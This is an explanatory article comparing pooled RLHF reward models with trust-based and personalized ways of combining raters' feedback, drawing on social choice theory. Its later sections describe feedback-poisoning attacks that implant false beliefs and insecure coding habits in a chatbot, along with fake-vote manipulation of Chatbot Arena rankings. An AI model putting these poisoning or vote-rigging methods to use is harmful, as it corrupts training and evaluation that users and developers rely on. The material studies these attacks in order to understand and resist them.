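# One reward for everyone or trust between raters: two ways to combine human feedback for AI

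## The question, and a small example to test the answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Raters compare or score responses, and developers fit a second model to predict those judgments. Developers then train the AI to give responses that the second model predicts raters will favor. The method became widely known when OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and it still shapes the tone and judgment of most chatbots.

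Raters disagree, so someone has to decide how to combine their ratings. A developer can pool everyone's ratings into one reward that applies to every user, or give each user answers shaped by the ratings of people that user trusts, directly or through a chain of others. The choice affects who can game the system, whose views count, and whether the resulting scores are consistent with each other.

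### How ratings become a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons, usually by showing a rater two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use them to fit a reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Third, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

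The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each response $i$ a hidden score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

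The language model then trains on the objective

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The last term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs. Developers include it because the reward model only approximates what people want. Push hard enough on the approximation and the result is text that scores well and that nobody likes.

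The score $r_i$ does not depend on who made the comparison, so the formula treats two people with opposite preferences exactly like one person who wavers. The fitted scores fall between their preferences, roughly according to the number of votes on each side.

RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after the initial training. For mathematics and code, they increasingly reward answers that a program can check, so raters' opinions matter little there. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train on the comparisons themselves, but the problem of whose comparisons count remains.

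### Noise, and disagreement that isn't noise

It would be right to treat raters as one wavering judge if every disagreement were a slip, and slips are common. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers and then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one answer slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%). The sample is tiny, but coin flips would give 50%, so a fair amount of what looks like disagreement between two people would also appear if one person judged the same pair twice.

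Slips can't explain all the disagreement between raters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and found that raters of the same response differed in 85.3% of cases. That figure counts a 4 against a 5 as a disagreement, so it can't separate conflict from noise on its own. The differences between groups are better evidence, because random slips would not line up with gender and ethnicity. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

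The same researchers then trained models on one set of ratings combined in five ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking the majority vote on each response. Some of that gap may come from the amount of data, since a majority vote turns several ratings into one training example. The toxicity scores also came from an AI model (GPT-4o-mini). Still, the same ratings from the same people produced models that behaved differently depending on how the ratings were combined.

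Combining feedback can also discard answers that most people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three raters and three responses for each of 107 prompts. One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, when Malaysia itself formed. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won a majority, so any method that keeps a single winner discards a response that most raters accepted. That loss is real whatever caused it, but the 79% is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce two or more majority-backed responses on about 80% of prompts.

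How to combine ratings depends partly on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Raters may extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for, so a rater who departs from that judgment is wrong. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and on factual matters expertise should count. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decision binds the developers even when the developers disagree. A majority vote suits the extension role well enough, but using it in the authority role needs a moral argument. Trust between raters seems to fit the evidence role best, since a user who trusts someone's ratings is deciding whose evidence to believe, though a user could also let that person decide for them, as with a proxy vote.

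### Taste, trust and identity

"Personalized" feedback can mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A system can estimate someone's personal taste from their own ratings and fill in missing ratings using people who rated things similarly, without asking anyone whom they trust. *CoPL* (2025) applies this to reward models by linking users to the responses they preferred and sharing information between users with similar choices.

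Personal trust is about whose ratings should count for someone. *Personalised and Dynamic Trust in Social Networks* (Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer, 2009) gives the case of a user who reads travel books but respects another user's knowledge of gardening. The two may have no rated item in common, so the system cannot measure their similarity, but it can still use a trust link to pass on the gardening advice. However, people have to tell the system whom they trust. In practice, taste and trust overlap. Walter and colleagues assume that people connected by trust think alike, and their system raises a user's trust in a contact whose recommendations match the user's own ratings. That works for films but less well for medical answers, where the point of trusting a doctor is that she may be right when the patient's own rating is wrong.

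Trust in identity concerns only whether an account belongs to a real, distinct person, not whether that person has good judgment. It matters because of the Sybil attack, in which one party gets many votes by controlling many fake accounts. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

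A company that hires its raters knows roughly who they are, but an open site has less information about them. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government service that collects the general public's preferences between AI responses. Any project of that kind has to consider fake accounts. Checking that an account belongs to a human only partly solves the problem. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) points out that millions of people online have no identification, biometric checks raise privacy risks, and attackers can hijack verified accounts.

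### Global and personal trust scores

If people state whom they trust, their statements form a trust graph, a network in which an arrow from Ana to Ben means that Ana trusts or vouches for Ben. There are two quite different ways to compute numbers from this graph.

A global trust score is one number per person, the same whoever asks. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links pointing to them, supplies the usual recipe. Adapted to people, it sets the score $c_i$ of person $i$ at

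$$c_i = (1-\beta) + \beta \sum_{j \text{ trusts } i} \frac{c_j}{n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of people whom $j$ trusts and $\beta$ is a constant, typically around 0.8. Trust from someone with a high score is worth more, and someone who trusts many people gives each of them less.

A personal trust score belongs to a pair: how far should $i$ trust $j$? Walter and colleagues define it as

$$\tilde{T}_{ij} = S_{ij} + \beta \sum_{k} S_{ik}\,\tilde{T}_{kj}$$

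where $S_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s direct trust that goes to $j$. So Ana's trust in a stranger comes from how much her contacts trust him, weighted by how much she trusts them, and each further link in the chain costs another factor of $\beta$. To predict how Ana would rate something, the system averages other people's ratings, weighted by her (rescaled) trust in them.

The example has four people and $\beta = 0.8$. Ana trusts only Ben, Ben trusts only Cora, Cora trusts nobody, and Dev has no links at all. The global scores are 0.2 for Ana and Dev, 0.36 for Ben and 0.49 for Cora. Cora's ratings therefore count most for everybody, including Dev, who has no link to her. Ana's personal scores are 1 for Ben, 0.8 for Cora and 0 for Dev, so Ben ranks above Cora for her. Dev's personal scores are all zero, so the method is no use to him until he trusts someone. Personal scores are also more work,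 since a thousand people need a thousand global scores but up to a million personal ones.

### Nobody has built this into a reward model yet

As of December 2026, no publicly known reward model in use spreads trust between human raters. Several projects come near. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a trust weight for each rater while fitting a shared reward, and can make the weight negative to reverse the choices of a persistently contrary rater. But the weights come from the training data, and no rater vouches for another. The method also needs a reliable majority, and it can treat a sincere minority as saboteurs. *EigenBench* (2025) uses the EigenTrust algorithm to spread trust, but among AI models that judge one another. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) passes votes along a graph whose voters are groups of sampled answers from a language model, and presents this as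 the first use of any such graph for that purpose. *ConnectionMind* (2026), from Meta, trains a language model to search a social network for items to recommend, but its rewards follow fixed rules.

The closest working system is Tournesol, a site where volunteers judge online videos rather than chatbot answers. Vouches between people help set each person's voting rights. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the software behind the site. Tournesol's founders hoped to use its judgments for language models too, but *Tournesol* (2021) calls this an open research challenge.

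So the evidence about trust between raters has to come from other systems: encrypted email, product reviews, file sharing, fact-checking on social media and video ratings. Some of it should carry over, because whether fake accounts can gain trust in a graph depends mostly on the graph, whatever people are rating. Other parts may not, because those systems mostly score items that people have already rated, while a reward model has to predict scores for responses nobody has seen. The language model is then trained against those predictions, including the errors. Hired raters who have never met also have no explicit trust links between them, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) points out that graph-based methods need such links to start from.

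### Three tests

The first question about any method is how well it resists manipulation. One threat is fake accounts, and another is the mistaken vouch, a trust arrow from an honest person to a fake or hostile account, which can leak trust to all the attacker's other accounts. Real people can also cheat with a single account by exaggerating. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by reporting false preferences.

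Fairness between raters covers how much influence each person has and what a minority ends up with. Lambert cites the impossibility theorems of social choice theory, which show that no method of combining preferences can satisfy every reasonable fairness criterion at once.

Coherence means that the scores form a consistent ordering, give different users compatible answers, and stay stable as new ratings arrive. How much compatibility between users matters depends on the subject. It's fine for two users to get different jokes, but they should get the same year for the same event.

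### Nine raters and four responses

We can compare the methods on a small example. Six raters in group A and three in group B score four responses to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. Response X is what group A wants, Y is what group B wants, Z is a compromise, and W is an advertisement.

| Response | Each rater in A (6) | Each rater in B (3) | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
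| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean picks X. If each group goes by its own ratings, A gets X and B gets Y. A rule that seeks agreement picks Z: rank each response by the lower of its two group averages, for instance, and Z scores 0.6 while everything else scores 0. (Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, formerly Twitter, works in this spirit.)

None of these is the right answer in general. If the prompt asks for a wedding toast, Z may be the best choice for a mixed audience. If it asks for a fact and group A has it right, Z is a weaker version of the correct answer. The example also leaves out noise and assumes that a 0.6 means the same thing from everyone, which we have no reason to believe of real raters. Plain comparisons would lose the 0.6 and record only that A's raters put X above Z and Z above Y.

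An attacker may also add seven fake accounts that give W a 1 and everything else a 0. The nine honest raters still outnumber the fakes, but they want different things, while the fakes all support W.

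## A single reward model fitted to everyone's feedback

The usual form of RLHF pools everyone's comparisons without identifying who made them. If group A prefers X to Y, group B prefers Y to X, and group A supplies two-thirds of the comparisons, the reward model is fitted only to the combined result that X beats Y two times in three.

### Pooling counts wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to everyone's feedback rank the responses by their Borda count, an old voting rule that gives a response one point for every rival a voter places below it. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, data are unlimited, and the reward model can give any response any score.

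The reason is short. At the best fit, the wins that the formula predicts for each response add up to the wins it really had:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} (\text{share of raters who prefer } i \text{ to } j)$$

If the two sides differed, a small change to $r_i$ would lower the penalty. A response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the rankings by score and by wins must agree.

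The table below shows the count for the nine raters and four responses, with a tie worth half a point. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the same comparisons, with W set to zero.

| Response | Points from A (6 raters) | Points from B (3 raters) | Borda total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 | 1.5 | 19.5 | 2.07 |
| Z | 12 | 6 | 18 | 1.86 |
| Y | 3 | 9 | 12 | 1.08 |
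| W | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

X wins, as it did with the mean, but not by much. The fitted gap between X and Z implies that 55% of raters prefer X to Z, but 67% do. One number per response can't reproduce all six win rates, so the fit spreads the error across them.

The order also depends on which responses are in the dataset. Suppose a fifth response is added, a slightly clumsier copy of Z that every rater places just below Z. X then has 25.5 points and Z has 27, so Z wins, even though no rater has changed their mind about X or Z and six of the nine still put X first. This case is plausible because the responses come from a language model, which often produces near-copies.

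### What pooling does well

Much disagreement between raters is noise, and pooling their feedback is a simple way to remove it. The people in the last section who judged the same pairs twice repeated their choice 68% of the time. We would expect that rate if each person picked the response they really prefer 80% of the time and slipped otherwise, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If nine such people share a preference and slip independently, the majority will pick the response they prefer about 98% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more general result: if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

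Pooling also gives each parameter of the reward model more data. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between pooled and separate models as a trade-off between bias and variance. A separate model for each person avoids the bias of mixing unlike preferences, but it learns only from that person's comparisons. In the simplest case, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so nine people who want the same thing and pool their data get about a third of the error each would have alone.

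A single reward model also sets one standard. A developer can publish it, outsiders can test it, and people who dislike its judgments can argue about them in public. It also ranks responses the same way for everyone, which is hard to give up for factual questions.

### When raters want different things

The condition in that noise result fails when some people care far more than others about a particular response. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of users lose one unit of convenience when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain fifty units. The average user gains 9.2 units, but four out of five comparisons favor the response that omits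 the grant, so a chatbot trained on the pooled reward learns to leave it out.

A comparison records which response someone prefers and not how much, so a strong preference counts about as much as a mild one. More data doesn't solve this: the same paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. (Counting intensity has its own danger, as the authors point out, because it gives power to whoever holds the most extreme views.)

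The researchers also measured this effect in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which mixes comparisons from raters who judged helpfulness with comparisons from raters who judged harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a reward model fitted to the harmlessness labels alone preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, and one fitted to the helpfulness labels alone did so 52.4% of the time. A model fitted to both sets of labels preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time.

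The remedy keeps a single model but has it predict a range of scores for each response, which is wide where the data conflict. Judging each response by the low end of its range cut the figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the original pooled model. So a pooled model can flag conflict between raters without information about who they are. It still can't determine which raters to follow, and caution is an easier choice for harmful requests than for college advice.

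How much benefit can pooling lose? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a ratio they call distortion. It divides the average benefit users could have had, if the developer had known everyone's true preferences, by the average benefit they get from the trained model, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Each user's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a steepness $s$. At high $s$, people nearly always choose the response they like better, even when they like it only a little better. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

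$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is 1.08 at $s=1$, 2.5 at $s=5$ and 5.0 at $s=10$.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. At $s=5$, suppose about 2.5% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special response and 0 from any other. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.01 from any other. The minority chooses the special response almost every time, and the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time, so every comparison in the dataset comes out at 50–50. The special response is worth 2.5 times as much to the average user as any other, but it can't be identified from the data.

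Pooled RLHF does worse than this unavoidable minimum. If nothing limits how far the language model can move from its starting point, the loss is proven to be at most the square of the formula above, or 6.4 at $s=5$. With the usual penalty on drift, the loss can grow exponentially with $s$. In the example behind this result, most comparisons set two responses, a and b, against a popular third one that the language model almost never produces. The reward model fits the popular response accurately but ranks a and b in the wrong order. Because the drift penalty keeps the popular response out of reach, only the order of a and b affects the outcome. Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats head to head, always achieves the minimum loss.

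These are worst cases, and the exponential one has been shown only when raters compare responses quite unlike those the model writes. It is still an open question whether it can also occur when the two match. Gölz and colleagues also note that public chatbot leaderboards fit the same formula to users' votes. They prove that the loss can grow without limit under certain ways of pairing the options. This concerns them because the leaderboard Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, but they leave for later work whether this makes its rankings worse.

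### A unanimous preference can lose

Social choice theorists judge a voting rule by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Under Pareto optimality, a response that every rater prefers to another must score higher than the other. Under pairwise majority consistency, if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the rule must return that ranking. Borda count meets Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency.

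Real reward models can't assign scores arbitrarily, though, because they compute them from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, which is roughly what the last layer of a real reward model computes. It proves that Bradley-Terry fitting can then break both axioms. For example, the fitted reward may favor one response even when all raters prefer the other.

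A fitted reward model can contradict a preference that every rater shares. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show this with an example that needs only one rater. Each response has two features, and the rater's own score is half the first feature plus the whole of the second. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.1, 0.1), so the rater scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05 and prefers c to b. Suppose the size of the reward model's weights is limited, so that it can't raise one weight without lowering the other. Separating a from b and c reduces the penalty most, and only the first feature does that, so the best fit puts nearly all its weight there. Response c then scores about −0.09 and falls below b. With several raters, the limit is unnecessary because their disagreements already penalize large weights.

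A more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with bounded weights. They also show that it holds when the reward is a weighted sum of features, if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison always differ by the same amount. Real data don't meet these conditions, though developers do choose which pairs to show raters. Even with data that do, the majority condition can fail. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that counts how many other responses each response beats by majority vote, then builds the best ranking the features allow without overruling any unanimous preference. This rule meets both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives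 linear programs whose solutions also meet them.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to beat existing methods. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes rare as the number of raters grows. They think failing to respect it matters most when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as honesty and harmlessness. With many raters, breaking the majority condition seems more serious.

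### Exaggeration and fake accounts

So far every rater has been honest, but raters who understand the rule have a reason to misreport, a consequence Siththaranjan and colleagues drew from the Borda result. Group B gets nothing from X and would much rather have Z. If two of B's three raters report a 1 for Z instead of 0.6, the mean for Z rises from 0.60 to 0.69 and beats X at 0.67. Misreporting also works with plain comparisons. If two B raters put Z first and X strictly last, Z gets 20 points against 18.5 for X.

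Now add the seven fake accounts, which give the advertisement W a 1 and everything else a 0.

| Response | Mean, honest raters | Mean with fakes | Median, honest raters | Median with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.67 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| W | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

The mean puts the advertisement first, although the fakes are a minority. The median keeps W at 0 as long as honest raters outnumber fakes, because at least half of W's ratings must be above 0 before its median can rise. But the fakes still lower X's median from 1 to 0, which makes Z the winner, and three fakes would have been enough to do this. The median protects people from a response that no honest rater wants, but it does much less to protect one honest group from another when the groups disagree.

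Comparisons make the attack a little harder. If the fakes put the advertisement, W, first and treat the rest as tied, X stays ahead by 26.5 points to 25.5, so the attacker also has to rank X low. If six fakes rank the responses W, Y, Z, X and one ranks them W, X, Y, Z, W wins with 25.5 points and X drops to last place with 21.5.

### What it costs to remove the incentive to lie

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a training method can make honest feedback every rater's best strategy. It assumes that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of features, that raters care about how the final model behaves, and that the developer wants to maximize average benefit.

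Existing methods fail even in simple cases, because a rater can gain by lying. Suppose Ana cares only about a response's first feature and Ben only about its second. One response has ½ of each feature, and another has ¾ of the first and none of the second. If both raters are honest, the balanced response wins by a total of 1 to ¾, and Ana gets ½. If Ana pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the balanced response's total drops to ½, the other response wins, and she gets ¾.

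The damage can be far worse. In another construction, all raters but one mildly prefer the same response, and the last rater gets a tiny benefit from a different one. That rater claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values and that only their response has. The method then chooses their response, and average benefit falls from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. This happens because the other raters' preferences are so mild that a single claim at full strength outweighs all of them together. If those preferences were stronger, one liar would do less harm.

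A strategyproof method, under which no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, would stop this. But with $k$ raters, any such method achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. The proof works by treating training as an election.

1. Take any election with $k$ voters. Make each candidate a response with a feature of its own. Let each voter be a rater who gets a benefit of 1 from their favorite, just under 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest.
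2. Train on their feedback and declare the model's response the winner. If no rater can gain by lying to the training method, no voter can gain by lying in this election.
3. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result from the 1970s, covers every such election without chance that at least three candidates can win. It says that only a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favorite, leaves nobody a reason to lie.
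4. Now let the dictator's favorite be everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice be everyone else's favorite. The dictatorship yields a total benefit of about 1, when the other response would have yielded almost $k$.

If only two candidates can ever win, an election may leave every voter wanting neither. Choosing the winner by lottery doesn't help much, because Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules that choose between two fixed candidates. If every voter has a different favorite response but all share the same second choice, such a lottery will almost never pick that second choice, even though it suits everyone.

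With nine raters the guarantee is only 11%, but the result in the example is much better than the worst case. If one rater is picked at random and their favorite is served, X comes up two thirds of the time and Y one third. The average benefit is 0.56, or 83% of what X gives, and nobody can gain by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this method, called random dictatorship, is strategyproof when preferences are weighted sums of features. It also shows that pooled RLHF approaches random dictatorship when every rater always picks the response they prefer and all raters label every type of question in the same proportions. In that case a rater can lie about which response is better but not about how much better. But the match holds only while the model gives each answer about as often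 as raters chose it. Training it hard toward the top score brings back the majority winner and the incentive to lie.

Another approach is to give raters an incentive to be honest. Park and colleagues design charges based on each rater's effect on the result, similar to those in some auctions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes that reward raters based on how their answers relate to other people's. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts each worker's weight over time so that honest feedback earns more influence or pay in the long run. These methods suit hired raters better than volunteers, and an advertiser may treat the charge as a business expense.

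### A median that resists most lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the $1/k$ limit by narrowing the problem. Their algorithm, the pessimistic median, fits separate feature weights to each rater's comparisons and estimates a margin of error for them. It then takes the median weight for each feature across raters and picks the model behavior with the best result under the least favorable weights within those margins.

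The method depends on the strong assumption that the language model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. (Geometrically, its possible average features fill a box.) Raters then in effect vote separately on whether each feature should increase or decrease, and only the sign of the median weight matters, so a rater who wants more humor gains nothing by exaggerating. In real text, features are linked. A more detailed answer is usually longer, for example, so a rater could lie about one feature to get the other.

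Under that assumption, with $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is of the order

$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $\kappa$ is larger when the rater's comparisons leave some possible behaviors untested. Some incentive remains because estimation errors can flip a median's sign. If all are honest, the loss in average benefit is of the order

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

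up to logarithms and a similar coverage factor. More raters shrink the left-hand term but enlarge the right-hand one, so doubling the number of raters takes four times as many comparisons from each just to hold the right-hand term steady. For raters who all want the same thing, where plain pooling would gain from every extra person, this guarantee gets worse.

The left-hand term also relies on the median being close to the mean, which is reasonable if opinions spread evenly around a center but not if they are lopsided. For example, if two thirds of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and one third give it −3, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.33, and adding more raters doesn't close that gap. The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so it resists exaggeration but can also override a minority with a lot at stake. It works best on accounts that have already passed some other check,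 and the section on Tournesol returns to that combination.

### Attacks on pooled feedback

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what an ordinary user could do to a chatbot that learns from its users' votes. The attacker could only write prompts and vote on the answers. In the basic test, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 feedback examples, aiming to make a small open model treat a made-up animal as real. The model chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions before training and in 65% afterwards. Its general knowledge scores barely changed, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the attack.

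The number of bad examples mattered much more than their share. With false financial news, the model already picked the false option 34% of the time before the attack. Adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised that to 73%. The researchers suspect that ordinary feedback on other subjects doesn't counteract the false claim. If so, the median would have this problem too. In the example, nine honest raters had scored W, but if only the attacker has rated a subject, an honest majority elsewhere in the dataset doesn't help.

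The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. When asked about the invented animal and the false news, it mostly answered from what it had known before, and even with half of 10,000 examples poisoned, only 16% of answers repeated the falsehood. The model picked up insecure programming habits more easily, and they appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions. The main tests used a method that learns directly from up and down votes. With DPO instead, the model preferred the false statement in only 11% of two-option questions and repeated it in 5% of free answers. None of these tests fitted a separate reward model, and commercial systems may filter feedback in ways the researchers couldn't examine.

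Leaderboards give cleaner evidence about the Bradley-Terry formula itself. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site fits scores to the votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that an attacker could recognize a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time, and simulates adding dishonest votes to past data. In the simulation, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, although that model already had about 20,000. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. Because the attacker had to wait for the right model to appear, casting the 696 votes required about 45,000 visits. The site's operators knew of no real attempts at the time and were adding logins and stronger bot checks. In a similar simulation in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024),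 dishonest votes making up 10% of the total moved each of three models by more than four places.

Logins and bot checks make fake votes harder to cast, but don't change how much each one counts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging, such as those that always elect a response that beats every rival by majority vote, if there is one. Such rules should make attacks harder still, though the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that they too can be manipulated.

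### What group B gets

Under the pooled reward, group B gets X, which is worth nothing to it, even though B makes up a third of the raters. If the split had been five to four, Z would have won on both the mean and the Borda count. Pooling can therefore lead to a compromise when the minority is close to half the population, but a smaller minority may get nothing.

A max-min objective maximizes the benefit to the worst-off group, so it picks the compromise Z. The average falls from 0.67 to 0.60, a seemingly small loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of a wider family of objectives, in which the developer maximizes average benefit subject to a limit on how badly any person or group may do. If B must get at least 0.3 on average, the best policy serves X half the time and Z the other half. Group A then gets 0.8, B gets 0.3, and the average is 0.63.

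The protection has weak points. Someone has to decide which groups count or estimate them from the data, and a benefit of 0.6 has to mean the same thing in each group. Every recognized group also gets nearly a veto. If the seven fakes pass for a group, the worst-off score of all four responses is 0, so the objective rates Z and the advertisement equally. Real groups can also game the method by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that Ana's lie from the earlier example still works under a method called MaxMin-RLHF, even if Ben likes both features equally. By claiming that the balanced response is worthless to her, Ana makes herself appear worse off than Ben.

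Max-min also gives everyone the same response, so it divides a loss that may be avoidable. In the example, no single response averages above 0.67, while giving each group its favorite would average 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that can answer differently depending on a user's groups, with the best fixed choice for each group as the benchmark. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, which served everyone the same mix, the worst-served group could have done 28% better with its best fixed choice, compared with 8% under the group-based method. The method protects only groups that the developer names in advance, and it requires knowing which of them each user belongs to.

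## Reward models fitted to individual raters

An individual reward model is fitted to one person's ratings, so the developer doesn't have to define groups. But someone who has compared ten pairs of responses hasn't provided enough data to train a reward model alone. The leading design learns a few reward functions from all raters' data, then fits only the mix of those functions to each person.

### A few shared functions and a mix for each person

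Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, took the idea from recommender systems. A table of every user's score for every film would be mostly blank, but a handful of underlying tastes can explain most of the entries that exist. Nobody can list every possible chatbot response in a table, so LoRe (short for low-rank reward modeling) uses functions that can score any text. User $i$'s reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

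$$r_i(x,y) = w_{i1}R_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{iB}R_B(x,y)$$

where everyone shares the functions $R_1$ to $R_B$, and the weights $w_{i1}$ to $w_{iB}$ belong to user $i$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The method has four steps.

1. Take an existing reward model and remove its last layer, which leaves 4,096 numbers describing each prompt and response. Each shared function is a weighted sum of those numbers.
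2. Collect comparisons and record who made each one.
3. Fit the shared functions and everyone's weights together, by minimizing
$$\sum_i \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{(x,y_c,y_r) \in D_i} \log\left(1+e^{-(r_i(x,y_c)-r_i(x,y_r))}\right)$$
where $D_i$ is the set of user $i$'s comparisons, $y_c$ is the response they chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected.
4. When a new user arrives, keep the shared functions fixed and find the weights that minimize the same penalty on that user's few comparisons.

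The penalty is the Bradley-Terry one from the first section, except that each user now has their own scores. Dividing by $|D_i|$ gives every user equal influence over the shared functions, however many comparisons they make. Earlier work showed that the developer needs only one language model per shared function, rather than one per user, because the developer can blend these models to suit any set of weights.

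In the example with groups A and B, suppose the fit finds two functions, one that matches A's scores and one that matches B's. We can multiply all the scores by ten, so that raters nearly always choose what they prefer. A user who puts weight $w$ on A's function and $1-w$ on B's then scores X at $10w$, Y at $10(1-w)$ and Z at 6. X scores highest if $w$ is above 0.6, Y if it is below 0.4, and Z in between. Group A therefore gets X, group B gets Y, and people with mixed tastes get Z, the compromise.

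A new user, Fay, compares X with Y and picks X. The best fit puts all her weight on A's function. She then picks Z over X, which lowers the best-fitting weight on A's function to 0.57 and changes her top response to Z. Two comparisons were enough to place her between the groups, but a single mistaken choice would have shifted her weight just as much.

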